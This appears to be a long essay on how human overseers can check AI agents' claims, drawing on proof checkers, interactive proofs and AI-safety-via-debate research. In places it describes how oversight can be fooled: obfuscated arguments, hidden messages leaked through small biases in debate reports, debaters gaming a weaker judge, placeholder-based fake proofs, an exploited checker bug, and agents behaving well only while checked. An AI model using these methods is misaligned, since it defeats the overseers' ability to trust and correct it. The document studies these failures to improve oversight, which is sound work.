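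Tyler Burge disagreed in 1998, comparing the computer to memory. Halfway through a proof, a mathematician may remember that she proved a lemma that morning. She uses the lemma without testing her memory, and her paper doesn't mention how reliable her memory is. She is entitled to rely on it unless she has a reason to doubt it. Burge thought Appel and Haken were entitled to rely on their computer in the same way, because it did the reasoning they would have done themselves, only faster. They didn't need evidence that it was working before they relied on it, though they would have lost their justification if they had found out that it was malfunctioning.

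Duede and Davey side with Burge, but they concede a good deal to Tymoczko by accepting that people have to test a computer to establish that it is doing their reasoning for them. The remaining disagreement is over whether those tests are part of the justification or only preparation for it, and the engineer does not need to settle that.

Burge contrasted the computer with a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody understands. If she has always been right, we have good inductive grounds for believing her, but Burge denied that we have the kind of justification that Appel and Haken had. Duede and Davey put neural networks in the same position as the genius. They imagine a network that sorts maps by whether four colours are enough and has never made a mistake. Its answers would deserve a lot of confidence, but they wouldn't amount to mathematical knowledge, because nobody knows what procedure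 the network follows.

The coding agent is rather like the genius, and the engineer's 70% is an inductive judgement of this kind. However, Duede and Davey think people could know a theorem even if the AI system that proved it is completely opaque and the proof is too long to read, provided the system writes the proof in a formal language. An ordinary program can then check the proof line by line, and at any moment we could say which inference it is checking and by which rule. For an overseer, such a checker is better than a good record because it examines the argument at hand. An agent that has been right 99 times may be wrong today, and its record would look the same either way.

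Burge's general idea that we may trust by default fits oversight less well. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Entitlement* describes an entitlement as a warrant whose grounds a person need not understand or even be able to recognise. Burge thought we are entitled in this way to accept what people tell us, as long as we understand the claim and have no stronger reason to doubt it. The engineer understands the claim that the setting lets only one request through. But her company has her review changes because it isn't willing to take the agent's word for them, so her review adds nothing if she accepts the agent's word by default.

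Trusting a checker by default is also risky. Lean is the most widely used language for formal proofs, and a small program called its kernel checks each step. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), Lean's creator describes how the kernel accepted an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, in July 2026. The proof exploited a bug in the kernel. A week-old version of the main independent checker also accepted the proof, because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after the report.

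If two checkers each pass 1% of unsound arguments and their mistakes are unrelated, only one unsound argument in 10,000 gets past both. The Collatz "proof" got past both because of how it was built, so this calculation can greatly underestimate the risk when someone is looking for bugs in the checkers. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports never having seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug unless somebody asked it to. That is reassuring about agents so far, but an overseer would still want measured error rates.

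### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper to explain them. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the length of a written version at about 60,000 pages.

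The people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, took about a day to certify the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) states that they have "full confidence" in it and gives four grounds:

- Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement.
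- Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with their own formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one.

None of these grounds requires anyone to understand why the hypothesis is true. They support it in another way, as in the fourth row of the table, with much lower error rates.

On the same day, another mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the hypothesis, which people had written for people to read. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) notes that within hours readers using AI models had reported problems in it. Anyone who had to bet on one of the two proofs should have chosen the other one, even though nobody could read it.

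Mathematicians and writers on mathematics mostly accepted that the proof was correct, but disagreed about how much that was worth. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected it to hold up, because a Lean certificate is the strongest check available, but thought it would take years to distil the ideas. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, writes that he values mathematics for its consistency and its "unparalleled reliability". Someone who shares those priorities loses little if people cannot follow the proof. Cutts (2026), in *AI is turning math into a science*, writes that mathematicians are used to being "telescope and astronomer in one", and that AI is changing this. In 1979, Tymoczko said something similar about a much smaller computation.

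### Did the checker pass the right claim?

A checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but somebody still has to check that the statement means what people think it means. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. But zero is a natural number in Lean, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. People would notice this mistake because no proof of the statement could compile. A mistake that made the theorem easier to prove would be more dangerous, because the proof would then compile.

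Buzzard also looked at the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI released in October 2026. Of 290 that came with Lean code, around 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in the code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said otherwise. Even when the code states the right theorem, the statement can take a lot of work to read. In another project, an AI system proved the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem in algebra, and its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of them.

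People also have to look out for shortcuts. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) mentions an audit that rejected 19 of 44 compiled proofs because they used a placeholder that tells Lean to assume a result without proving it. Software can easily detect this kind of cheating. Checking whether a statement means the right thing is harder, and Kallel (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, argues that making proof checking effortless only shifts the work to the few people qualified to judge what a statement means.

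The payments change could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the checker is given the statement "the database rejects any charge whose key it already holds". This is true even in case C, where customers pay twice because the keys expire, so the checker would pass a valid proof of it. If there is a 5% chance of a mismatch like this, and a pass gives the engineer no evidence of safety when there is one, then her confidence after a pass is about 98% instead of 99.5%. This more than quadruples the chance that she is approving an unsafe change.

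But she may be well placed to catch such a mismatch, because she knows what customers would complain about. Without understanding any of the proof, she could ask whether "already holds" covers a retry on the third day. An overseer with limited time may do better to spend it understanding the claim than following the argument.

The explanation the overseer reads can also differ from the proof that the checker passed. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a faulty written proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the expression equals 1 and the product equals −1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, ChatGPT found the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof, so Lean confirmed the theorem even though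 the written proof was wrong.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In one lemma, the paper gives a bound that needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest result in the Lean code needs five and reaches its bound by a different method. They conclude that the Lean code doesn't show the written proof to be right, though they don't claim the proof is wrong. An engineer who reads a clear explanation marked "verified" could make the same mistake as a reader who trusts every lemma in that paper. She would have good grounds to believe the conclusion, but the mark wouldn't give her grounds to believe the reasons in the explanation.

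### Certain but not understood

Buzzard said what is missing from the Riemann proof: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, pairs this remark with a lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao, who wants mathematicians to give less credit for proving something first and more for "proof digestion", which includes explaining a result, refereeing it and eventually finding "its right proof rather than its first proof". *The Wandering Must Continue* (2026) argues that funding bodies may decide they no longer need to pay for human understanding once machines can produce and check proofs.

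*Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) explains why the problem is new. When people could confirm a proof only by reading it, they came to understand it in the process. An exact checker can confirm a proof without anyone understanding it. Code review has worked much like reading proofs. An engineer who works through an argument about duplicate charges also learns how retries behave, and may notice that the agent has solved the wrong problem. If a checker does this work for her, the company gets a more reliable answer to the question it asked, but she may learn less about the system and may not notice if the company asked the wrong question.

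She also can't predict what would happen if conditions changed. Suppose the checker passes the change, which is safe because the database keeps its keys for a week. Six months later, a colleague wants to save storage by deleting keys after a day. Someone who understood the original argument would object, but someone who knew only that it had passed would have no reason to unless the company ran the check again. This may not matter for a single approval, but payments systems keep changing, and people often ask reviewers about those changes.

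Mathematicians can recover from accepting an argument they don't understand more easily than overseers can. The Riemann hypothesis will remain true while they work out why, and the Lean and Mathlib communities say they look forward to explaining the proof's new ideas. An engineer who approves a change and plans to understand it later will probably have moved on to reviewing the next one before doing so.

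### Justifying the change to her

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, think that a proof must be intelligible and shareable among mathematicians to justify its conclusion, so a proof nobody can follow falls short. Mathematicians value proofs because they give reasons that don't depend on anyone's word. In practice mathematicians trust each other a great deal, but in principle any of them can check a proof alone.

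This position is compatible with what Duede and Davey argued in 2024, that people can know a theorem through a proof that no one could ever read. The checker lets mathematicians know that a correct proof exists, but De Toffoli and Duede want the proof itself to give mathematicians reasons. On their view, mathematicians could know that the Riemann hypothesis is true and still lack a proof of that kind.

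We can extend this into a view about oversight. A doctor may be justified in prescribing a drug without having justified it *to* a patient who has no idea why she should take it. On this view, justifying something to a person means giving her reasons that she can assess and, if they are bad, reject. The agent hasn't given such reasons in case B, however sound its argument is. An overseer who can't reject a reason provides little oversight, because if the engineer approves whatever the agent claims to have shown, the company would get the same result without her.

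The usual reply is that everyone relies on experts. No mathematician can personally verify every result, as *From Trust to Verification* (Simons Foundation, 2026) notes. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) gives the example of paracetamol, which people have taken for decades although nobody fully understands how it relieves pain. They trust it because of clinical trials and the institutions that regulate drugs. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) adds that human experts often can't explain their own judgements accurately. In studies, what experts attended to often differed from the reasoning they reported. We trust experts because they are reliable, so it would be odd to demand more of an AI system.

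This reply shows that the engineer doesn't need to follow the argument herself, but not that she can do without reasons she can assess. Patients, or at least their doctors, can find out whether a drug went through proper trials, and the engineer can ask how often the checker makes mistakes and who measured this. If the answers are good, she has a justification for the change, based on reasons about the checker rather than the database. The agent's own assurance is a much weaker justification. Paracetamol's reputation rests on millions of doses, whereas nobody has tried this particular change before, and the agent's work is what she is there to review.

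Babic and colleagues also argue that understanding isn't enough for trust. They imagine a simple, otherwise fair system for allocating donor organs that reduces a patient's chances by a tenth if she drives a red sports car. Anyone who understood this system would trust it less. That is true, but it is also a good argument for having overseers who understand, because a person who judged the system only by its general record might never notice the rule about cars. Their comparison with appeal judges supports a similar conclusion, since an appeal judge doesn't need to know the trial judge's real motives but can't find errors in the stated reasons unless she can follow them.

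For the engineer in case B, the obvious expert is her colleague who knows the database. He can assess the step, he didn't write it, and she can ask him questions. Suppose he accepts 95% of sound arguments and 5% of unsound ones. If he accepts this one, her confidence rises from 70% to about 98%, which is enough to approve the change even at the stakes described earlier. That rise depends on his having read the argument. If he clicks "approve" out of habit, as many of the testers in Anthropic's experiment seem to have done, her confidence should stay at 70%.

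## Can an overseer check a claim without following the argument for it?

A proof checker, or a colleague who knows the database, can check an argument so that the engineer doesn't have to. She can also test some claims herself without following any argument for them.

Suppose a colour-blind woman has two balls that look the same to her, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. She can hold them behind her back, toss a coin to decide whether to swap them, bring them out and ask him whether she swapped them. If the colours differ, he will be right every time. If they don't, he can only guess, with a one-in-two chance of being right. After twenty correct answers she has very good reason to believe him, although she still can't see any difference.

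Computer scientists have studied procedures like this, called interactive proofs, since 1985. A powerful *prover* tries to convince a weaker *verifier* that a claim is true. The procedure is *complete* if an honest prover will almost always succeed when the claim is true. It is *sound* if no prover, however clever or dishonest, is likely to succeed when the claim is false. A good record doesn't guarantee soundness, because a checker that passed 1% of faulty arguments last year may pass many more once somebody has studied its weaknesses. The woman's test doesn't have this problem, because her friend can't predict the next coin toss by studying earlier ones.

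### Checking a product without multiplying

Freivalds' test, from 1977, does the same for matrices, which are grids of numbers. Suppose matrix A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and matrix B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). An AI system gives A times B as C, with the rows (19, 22) and (43, 51), but the last number should be 50.

To test this, the verifier picks a random list of zeros and ones, such as (1, 1). She multiplies B by the list, which means multiplying each row by the list entry by entry and adding up, and gets (11, 15). Multiplying A by that result gives (41, 93). If C were correct, multiplying C by the original list would give the same answer, but it gives (41, 94). There are four lists she could have picked:

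| Random list | A times (B times the list) | C times the list | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Pass |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Pass |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Fail |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Fail |

A wrong product of any size passes one check with probability at most 1/2. Suppose an entry in C is wrong, and the verifier has chosen every number in her list except the one that multiplies this entry. Changing that number from 0 to 1 changes the mismatch in that row, so at most one of the two values can hide the error. If she uses a new random list for each check, a wrong product passes five checks at most about 3% of the time and twenty checks at most about once in a million.

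With grids this small, she could just as easily do the multiplication herself. But multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 grids the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications, while one check takes three million.

### When the person checking makes mistakes

The verifier in the classical theory is an algorithm that never slips. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, replace it with a person who questions a language model and may get a check wrong. Their main example is an organiser reviewing a conference schedule that the model says has no conflicts. The review goes like this:

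1. The schedule and the records behind it stay fixed. If the model revises the schedule, a new review begins.
2. The organiser chooses something to check and the model supplies the details. For example, she asks whether Lee can attend both of his sessions, and the model has to point to the two entries.
3. If the check fails, because one session starts before the other ends, she rejects the claim. If it passes, she adds to a running total of evidence.
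4. She accepts the claim when the total reaches a threshold that she set beforehand. If she runs out of rounds first, she rejects it, which means only that the model hasn't shown it to be true.

The organiser can also ask for clarification, but the answers don't count as evidence. A passed check counts as evidence only if a false claim has a known chance of failing it, regardless of the model's answers. She therefore has to choose at least some of her checks at random, because the model's answers could otherwise steer her away from the conflict.

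Suppose a false claim passes a correctly performed check with probability at most *q*, and the overseer performs the check correctly with probability at least *c*. She is sure to catch a false claim only if she makes no mistake and the check exposes the error, which happens with probability at least *c*(1 − *q*). Even if every mistake lets the false claim through, it passes with probability at most 1 − *c*(1 − *q*). For Freivalds' test, *q* is 1/2. If *c* is 99%, her mistakes raise the bound from 50% to 50.5%.

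| Checks | False claim passes all, no slips | False claim passes all, 1% slips | True claim passes all, 1% slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50.5% | 99% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 3.3% | 95% |
| 10 | 0.10% | 0.11% | 90% |
| 20 | 1 in 1,050,000 | 1 in 860,000 | 82% |

Occasional slips barely raise the chance that a false claim is accepted, because it would have to pass every round by luck. They raise the chance that a true claim is rejected much more, under the last column's assumption that a single slip is enough for rejection.

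The evidence starts at 1. Each passed check divides it by the bound for that check, so here it almost doubles, and a failed check reduces it to zero. If the verifier wants to accept at most 5% of false claims, she sets the threshold at 20 (1 divided by 0.05), which the evidence reaches after five passes. Zhang and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that a false claim has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching the threshold, however the model adapts its answers. When the claim is false, each check is like a bet that at best breaks even on average, and no strategy can make a series of such bets profitable on average. For the same reason, a gambler who starts with £1 and plays only fair games has at most a one in twenty chance of ever holding £20.

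Theorem 2 concerns true claims. Even an honest model may fail to support one, for instance by citing the wrong record. In each round, there is a chance that the model answers adequately and a chance that the verifier checks correctly. The probability that she accepts a true claim is at least the product of these chances over all the rounds. If both chances are 99% in every round, this lower bound is about 90% for five rounds.

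Neither theorem gives the probability that a claim is true once it has passed, because that probability also depends on how likely the claim was beforehand. With the table's error rates for five checks, someone who was 70% confident beforehand would end up about 98.5% confident.

### Five small checks or one large one

Extra checks make it harder for both false and true claims to pass, so a review can be too short or too long. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a reviewer checks claimed products of 20-by-20 matrices, and she may accept at most 5% of the false ones and reject at most 10% of the true ones. She has a fixed amount of effort, which she can put into one complete multiplication or divide among several of Freivalds' checks.

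| Review | False products accepted, at most | True products accepted, at least | Meets both targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| One complete multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% | No |
| Five of Freivalds' checks | 3.3% | 91.1% | Yes |

Doing the complete multiplication would expose any error if the overseer did it perfectly, but it is so long that she makes a mistake 6.2% of the time. Each small check misses half of all errors but is easier to do correctly, and she accepts a product only if it passes all five. With four checks she would accept too many false products, and with six she would reject too many true ones.

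However, Zhang and colleagues assumed rather than measured how demanding each task is. If the complete multiplication were half as demanding, it would meet both targets and do better than the small checks on true products. The example shows that dividing up a review can help, but finding out when it does would require testing real reviewers.

Random checks work well when a single error would show up in many of the possible checks. In the conference schedule, ten sessions produce 100 requirements, such as that two particular sessions don't have the same speaker at the same time. If only one requirement fails, a random check finds it one time in a hundred. An organiser who checks correctly 90% of the time would need 332 passed checks to reach the 5% threshold, and would almost certainly make a mistake along the way. She would do better to go through all 100 requirements once. Freivalds' test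 is much more efficient because one wrong number in the product affects the result for half of the random lists a checker might pick.

### What the simulations tested

Zhang and colleagues also report simulations in which one language model defended an answer and another accepted, rejected or challenged it. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 judged answers by the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6. The answers it accepted without revision were correct 93.5% of the time, compared with 51.1% for the rest. When Sonnet was instructed to defend an answer it knew to be wrong, Haiku accepted the answer in 6% of cases, or 9% if Sonnet also knew that the judge was a smaller model.

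On a harder set of 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, however, Haiku's approval was no evidence that an answer was right. It accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong initial answers without revision and only 25% of its right ones. In a stronger pair, Gemini 3.1 Pro did better as the judge of GPT-5.5, accepting 37% of its wrong answers and 74% of its right ones.

No humans took part in the simulations. The judging models read arguments and decided whether they were convinced, without running checks that had a known chance of exposing an error. The simulations therefore don't test either theorem or measure how often people make mistakes. They do suggest that questioning a prover without such checks works only if the questioner roughly understands the subject.

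### Adding a second AI system

Many of the decisions overseers make depend on human judgement, which nobody can write down as a formula. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) point out in *How to Avoid Debate* that the classical theory doesn't cover such tasks. No method with a single prover can handle all of them efficiently, because if the outcome depends on every one of a thousand judgements being right, the verifier has to check all thousand. They show that one prover is enough if the outcome would stay the same when a small fraction of the judgements were wrong, since the verifier can then check a random sample.

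One of their examples, a long legal contract, fits this condition badly because one disastrous clause can ruin it even if the others are all fine. They suggest making tasks more tolerant of error by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects against a careless reader, but the contract still depends on every clause.

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a different solution, called debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person judges between them. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might work for a change to a program. One system writes the code, and the other, the critic, says that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first system traces the function step by step. The critic picks out a step that relies on a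 software library, the first system cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the company runs a different version. The judge only has to look up the version number. In case C, where the argument about duplicate charges is wrong but convincing, a critic could say that the database deletes its keys after a day, and the engineer could settle the question by opening one settings file.

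The judge may need to read very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) consider a computation made up of simple steps, each with two inputs and one output. One debater writes down the result of every step, and the other points to a step that is wrong. For about a million steps, the judge needs to read at most 23 bits, of which 20 identify the step and three give its inputs and output. But the second debater has to find the wrong step first, and the paper assumes debaters with unlimited powers.

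### Flaws that nobody can find

Real debaters are limited, and a dishonest one can exploit this. Quick tests can show that a huge number isn't prime without finding any of its factors. A dishonest debater says that such a number is prime, and supports this with two claims, that it has no factor between 2 and some number X and that it has none between X and its square root. He chooses X so that the smallest factor is equally likely to be on either side. His opponent knows that one of the two claims is false but can't tell which. If she could always tell, she could keep narrowing the range until she found the factor.

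Elizabeth Barnes, Paul Christiano and others ran into this problem in 2020 when they tested debate with people arguing about physics questions. The dishonest debater could often build what researchers call an *obfuscated argument*, a long argument that both debaters knew was wrong but in which neither could find the mistake. Almost any step the judge checks will be correct. An opponent may also insist that an honest debater's long, sound argument must contain a mistake somewhere, and the judge has no obvious way to tell the two situations apart. The engineer in case B has the same difficulty with a single opaque step, except that in her case the experts can't help.

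One reply is to make the debaters write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this may be impossible, because even if the AI system's reasoning is short, the version that people can judge may be too long for the system to produce.

In their 2025 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead shift the burden of finding the mistake to the debater who wants the judge to accept a claim. That debater splits the claim into smaller ones, and the opponent only states how probable each of these is. The first debater must then pick a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. In the prime number example, the opponent can say 50% for each half. The dishonest debater also doesn't know where the factor is, so he can't show that either figure is wrong, and he loses.

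This protects the judge, but some honest arguments also lose. If a conclusion depends on many steps all being right, an opponent can defeat it by being slightly doubtful about each one. The method therefore works only for claims that have at least one "stable" argument, whose conclusion doesn't change when those probabilities change a little. (An early version of the paper defined stability wrongly, which made its main theorem incorrect. A version from July 2026 corrects this.)

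*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler method with stronger guarantees. Suppose an AI system called Alice says that most papers in a field support some statistical assumption.

- If she says that two-thirds of the papers support it, her opponent Bob can pick one of those papers at random. For the majority to be against her, at least a sixth of all the papers must be ones she has misdescribed, so he has at least one chance in four of picking one.
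- If she says that 50 of 99 papers support it, a single mistake could reverse the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. Under the rules he can object that her argument is too sensitive, and she loses.

Bob never has to know where the mistake is. But each claim about a paper may need its own argument, and Bob's chance of catching a false claim shrinks with each added level of argument. With three levels he catches a false claim at least one time in 64, so about 300 repetitions give a 99% chance of catching it. That is far fewer than the 970,299 judgements at the bottom of a tree that splits into 99 at each of three levels. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do substantially better if it can do nothing with human judgements except ask for them.

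They think people should distrust any argument that relies on fuzzy judgements and collapses if one of them is wrong. That is reasonable for a survey of the literature, but many safety arguments have this form. The payments change is safe only if the keys are unique, the database rejects repeats, the setting lets one request through, and the keys outlast the retries. Four steps are manageable, because if any are false, checking one at random finds a false one at least a quarter of the time. With a thousand steps, the chance could be as low as one in a thousand. A company can sometimes deal with this by changing the system rather than the argument. If a nightly job also found and refunded duplicate charges, customers would no longer permanently lose money because of one mistake about the keys.

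### Do judges decide better after a debate?

Reading a debate between AI systems can help people judge unfamiliar claims, but it leaves them much less accurate than an overseer needs to be. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, then chose again after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, gave 65.3%. Accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%) among people who instead questioned a single AI adviser assigned to either the right or the wrong answer.

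In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of AI models on programming and logic puzzles, with the weaker model in each pair as the judge. In three pairs, adding a critic made the judge better at telling right answers from wrong ones, mainly because it accepted fewer wrong ones. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at spotting mistakes, and the judge also checked what the critic said. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and once the critic had spoken, the judge did much less checking of its own and treated the criticism as testimony to summarise. Further rounds of argument after the critic's opening statement brought no measurable benefit. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense, since a critic who points to a line of code helps only if someone then looks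 at that line.

Developers can also train models to produce answers that are easier to check. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kirchner and others, who trained a model to write solutions that a weaker model could verify, and found that people short of time could also check them more easily. Zhang and colleagues also describe "self-proving models", which answer a question and then prove the answer to a fixed verifier. The verifier is sound against every prover, but the developers know only how often the model convinces it on average. This kind of training is safest with a sound verifier, because otherwise the model may learn to exploit the verifier's mistakes. Carro and colleagues mention recent work in which training debaters against a weaker AI judge improved mathematical accuracy, but the debaters also learned to game the judge.

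### Steering a judge with accurate evidence

Even if the judge reaches the right verdict, a debater may have influenced what else she believes. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) imagine a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is in fact unsafe, and plenty of evidence would show this. A debater who wants the judge to blame poor maintenance can choose the evidence that suggests it and still win honestly.

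Their mathematical result covers a narrower case, a long debate in which one side reports a series of probabilities and its opponent can challenge any report that is too far off. The reporting side shifts every report slightly in a direction that depends on the hidden message. Each shift is too small to challenge and hardly affects who wins, but over many rounds the transcript can reveal a lot about the message. Holland and colleagues propose letting the opponent also challenge the average error over recent rounds. By averaging over 100 rounds, the opponent can detect a consistent shift about ten times smaller than it could from a single round.

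This measures how much information the transcript contains, but no one tested whether that information changes what a judge believes. The proposed remedy also wouldn't catch the debater in the bridge example, whose evidence is accurate but selective. The engineer could face the same problem if an agent proved that the payments change is safe using only examples in which the current payment provider failed. She might then want to replace the provider, which nobody had asked her to consider.

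### What the overseer still has to understand

An overseer who relies on a check can skip the argument, but she has to understand the claim, how to carry out the check, and why passing it is evidence for the claim. Freivalds' test checks whether the matrix C is the product of A and B, but not whether A and B contain the right data. Similarly, a proof checked in Lean can establish a statement that differs from the claim people take it to establish.

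The reason a check is evidence is the easiest of these to neglect. Suppose the verifier lets the AI system choose the lists of zeros and ones, which may seem harmless because the arithmetic is the same. If the system chooses (1, 0) every time, the wrong product in the example passes all twenty checks. She would see the danger only if she knew that the test depends on her choosing the lists at random after the system has committed to an answer. A company could have a specialist design the check and write instructions for reviewers, but the reviewers might not notice a change that made the procedure worthless.

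For many safety questions, nobody has a check of this kind. Zhang and colleagues exclude contested judgements, which would include whether a risk is worth taking. They also exclude claims about how a program behaves on every input. If the engineer tested 3,000 randomly chosen retries and none led to a double charge, she could be 95% confident that fewer than one in a thousand do. But she would learn very little about a coincidence that happens once in ten million retries, or about an input that someone designed to cause trouble. A formal proof could cover every case if someone could state exactly what the program should do.

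Their method also needs evidence that the verifier can access, which is often missing when the claim is about what an AI system is trying to do. A check would be evidence that the coding agent has no hidden aims only if an agent with hidden aims had a known chance of failing the check, whatever it said or did. An agent that recognised the check and behaved well until it was over would pass every time, and nobody knows how to calculate the chance of catching it.

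## How can uptake be measured, and what do explanations do to people's judgement?

When nobody has a check with known error rates, the company relies on the engineer's judgement, so it needs to know whether she understood the agent's argument. Her approval and her feeling of having followed the steps are both weak evidence that she did. Researchers have tried several other measures, which capture different things.

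| Measure | What the person does | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rating | Says how well she understood | The feeling of understanding |
| "What if" questions | Says what would happen if something were different | Understanding of the matter |
| Prediction | Says what the system will do with a new case | Understanding of how the system behaves |
| Error detection | Says whether an output is right | Whether she accepts right outputs and rejects wrong ones |
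| Reconstruction test | Predicts from a written record when the agent would choose differently | Whether the record lets a reader understand the choice |

None of these directly measures uptake in Austin's sense, which means only that the engineer understands what the text says and recognises that it is an explanation. One could test that by asking her to put the argument in her own words.

### Asking people whether they understood

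Self-ratings are easy to collect, but people tend to overrate their understanding. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik et al., 2021) reports two studies, with 40 and 107 participants. People without technical training used explanations of single decisions to work out how a model behaves in general, and they rated their understanding lower once they had to put it to use. Psychologists call this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth, and it also occurs with everyday objects such as zips.

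People can also give high ratings to explanations that did not come from the model being explained. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked participants whether an explanation had helped them see how an AI model reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83% of the explanations that a different model wrote afterwards, but for only 56.5% of the reasoning traces that the original model produced before answering.

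### Asking "what if"

*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (Kim, 2018) borrows an example of a climate scientist who tells her young son that the world has warmed because of greenhouse gases. He believes her, and he is right to, but when someone asks him why, he can only repeat her words. If he understood, he could also say what would have happened without the gases.

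The grasp-ability test turns this into a measure. An explanation is good to the extent that its audience can answer relevant "what if" questions, provided the explanation is reasonably accurate, so that a persuasive falsehood doesn't pass, and the right answers aren't luck. Suppose a model classifies a bird as a cardinal, and the explanation is that a scarlet tanager would have black wings. The tester asks whether black wings would make the model's classification more or less likely. The test needs a fair number of questions, because someone who guesses between two answers will get at least four out of five right 19% of the time, and at least eight out of ten about 5% of the time.

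In case C, where the agent's argument is wrong but convincing, a good question to ask the engineer would be what happens to a retry on the third day. She would wrongly answer that the database rejects it. But the tester has to know the right answer, and anyone who knows it could reject the change without testing her. The test is therefore more useful for training reviewers, or for comparing kinds of explanation, than for live decisions.

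Researchers can also ask people to predict what a system will do. Xuan and colleagues designed a ten-question test about two credit applicants whom the participants had not seen, so that nobody could copy the answers from an explanation. For one question, participants had to say whether the model would give an applicant a higher or lower score if a particular feature increased.

These measures can give different results. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025) reports a randomised trial of explanations for a system that makes recommendations to groups. People who received explanations did not understand the system significantly better than people who received none, either by their own rating or when tested. Participants found "what if" tasks harder than predicting the system's output or spotting its errors. A reviewer who can do the easier tasks may therefore still be unable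 to tell how the system will behave when conditions change.

### Language that informs and language that secures approval

In *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, Lumbroso (2026) distinguishes two ways people and agents use language when one delegates work to the other. "Cybernetic" language coordinates action. For example, "Pass the salt" succeeds when somebody passes the salt. "Epistemic" language coordinates understanding, and it succeeds when it fits the facts and the listener can check that it does. Both uses are legitimate, but problems arise when a text looks like an explanation and only serves to get approval.

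Readers often can't tell from the wording alone which kind of explanation they have been given. Suppose an agent reports that two versions of a file conflicted and it kept the newer one. That might be an honest account or a way to avoid further questions. The report is easier to check if the agent adds that the older version still referred to a part of the system that no longer exists. The engineer can look this up, and the agent would have had to give a different reason if the older version had been the right one.

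Lumbroso therefore wants every consequential choice to come with the condition under which the agent would have chosen otherwise. For the payments change, this might be "I would not propose this if keys could expire before the last retry". To find out whether such conditions are more than decoration, Lumbroso proposes a reconstruction test:

1. A reader who took no part in the work receives only the record of the choice. The tester describes a change to the task, and the reader predicts whether the agent would now choose differently.
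2. The tester runs the same model twice from the original instructions, once as they were and once with the change. The model doesn't see the record.
3. The tester compares the prediction with what the model did.

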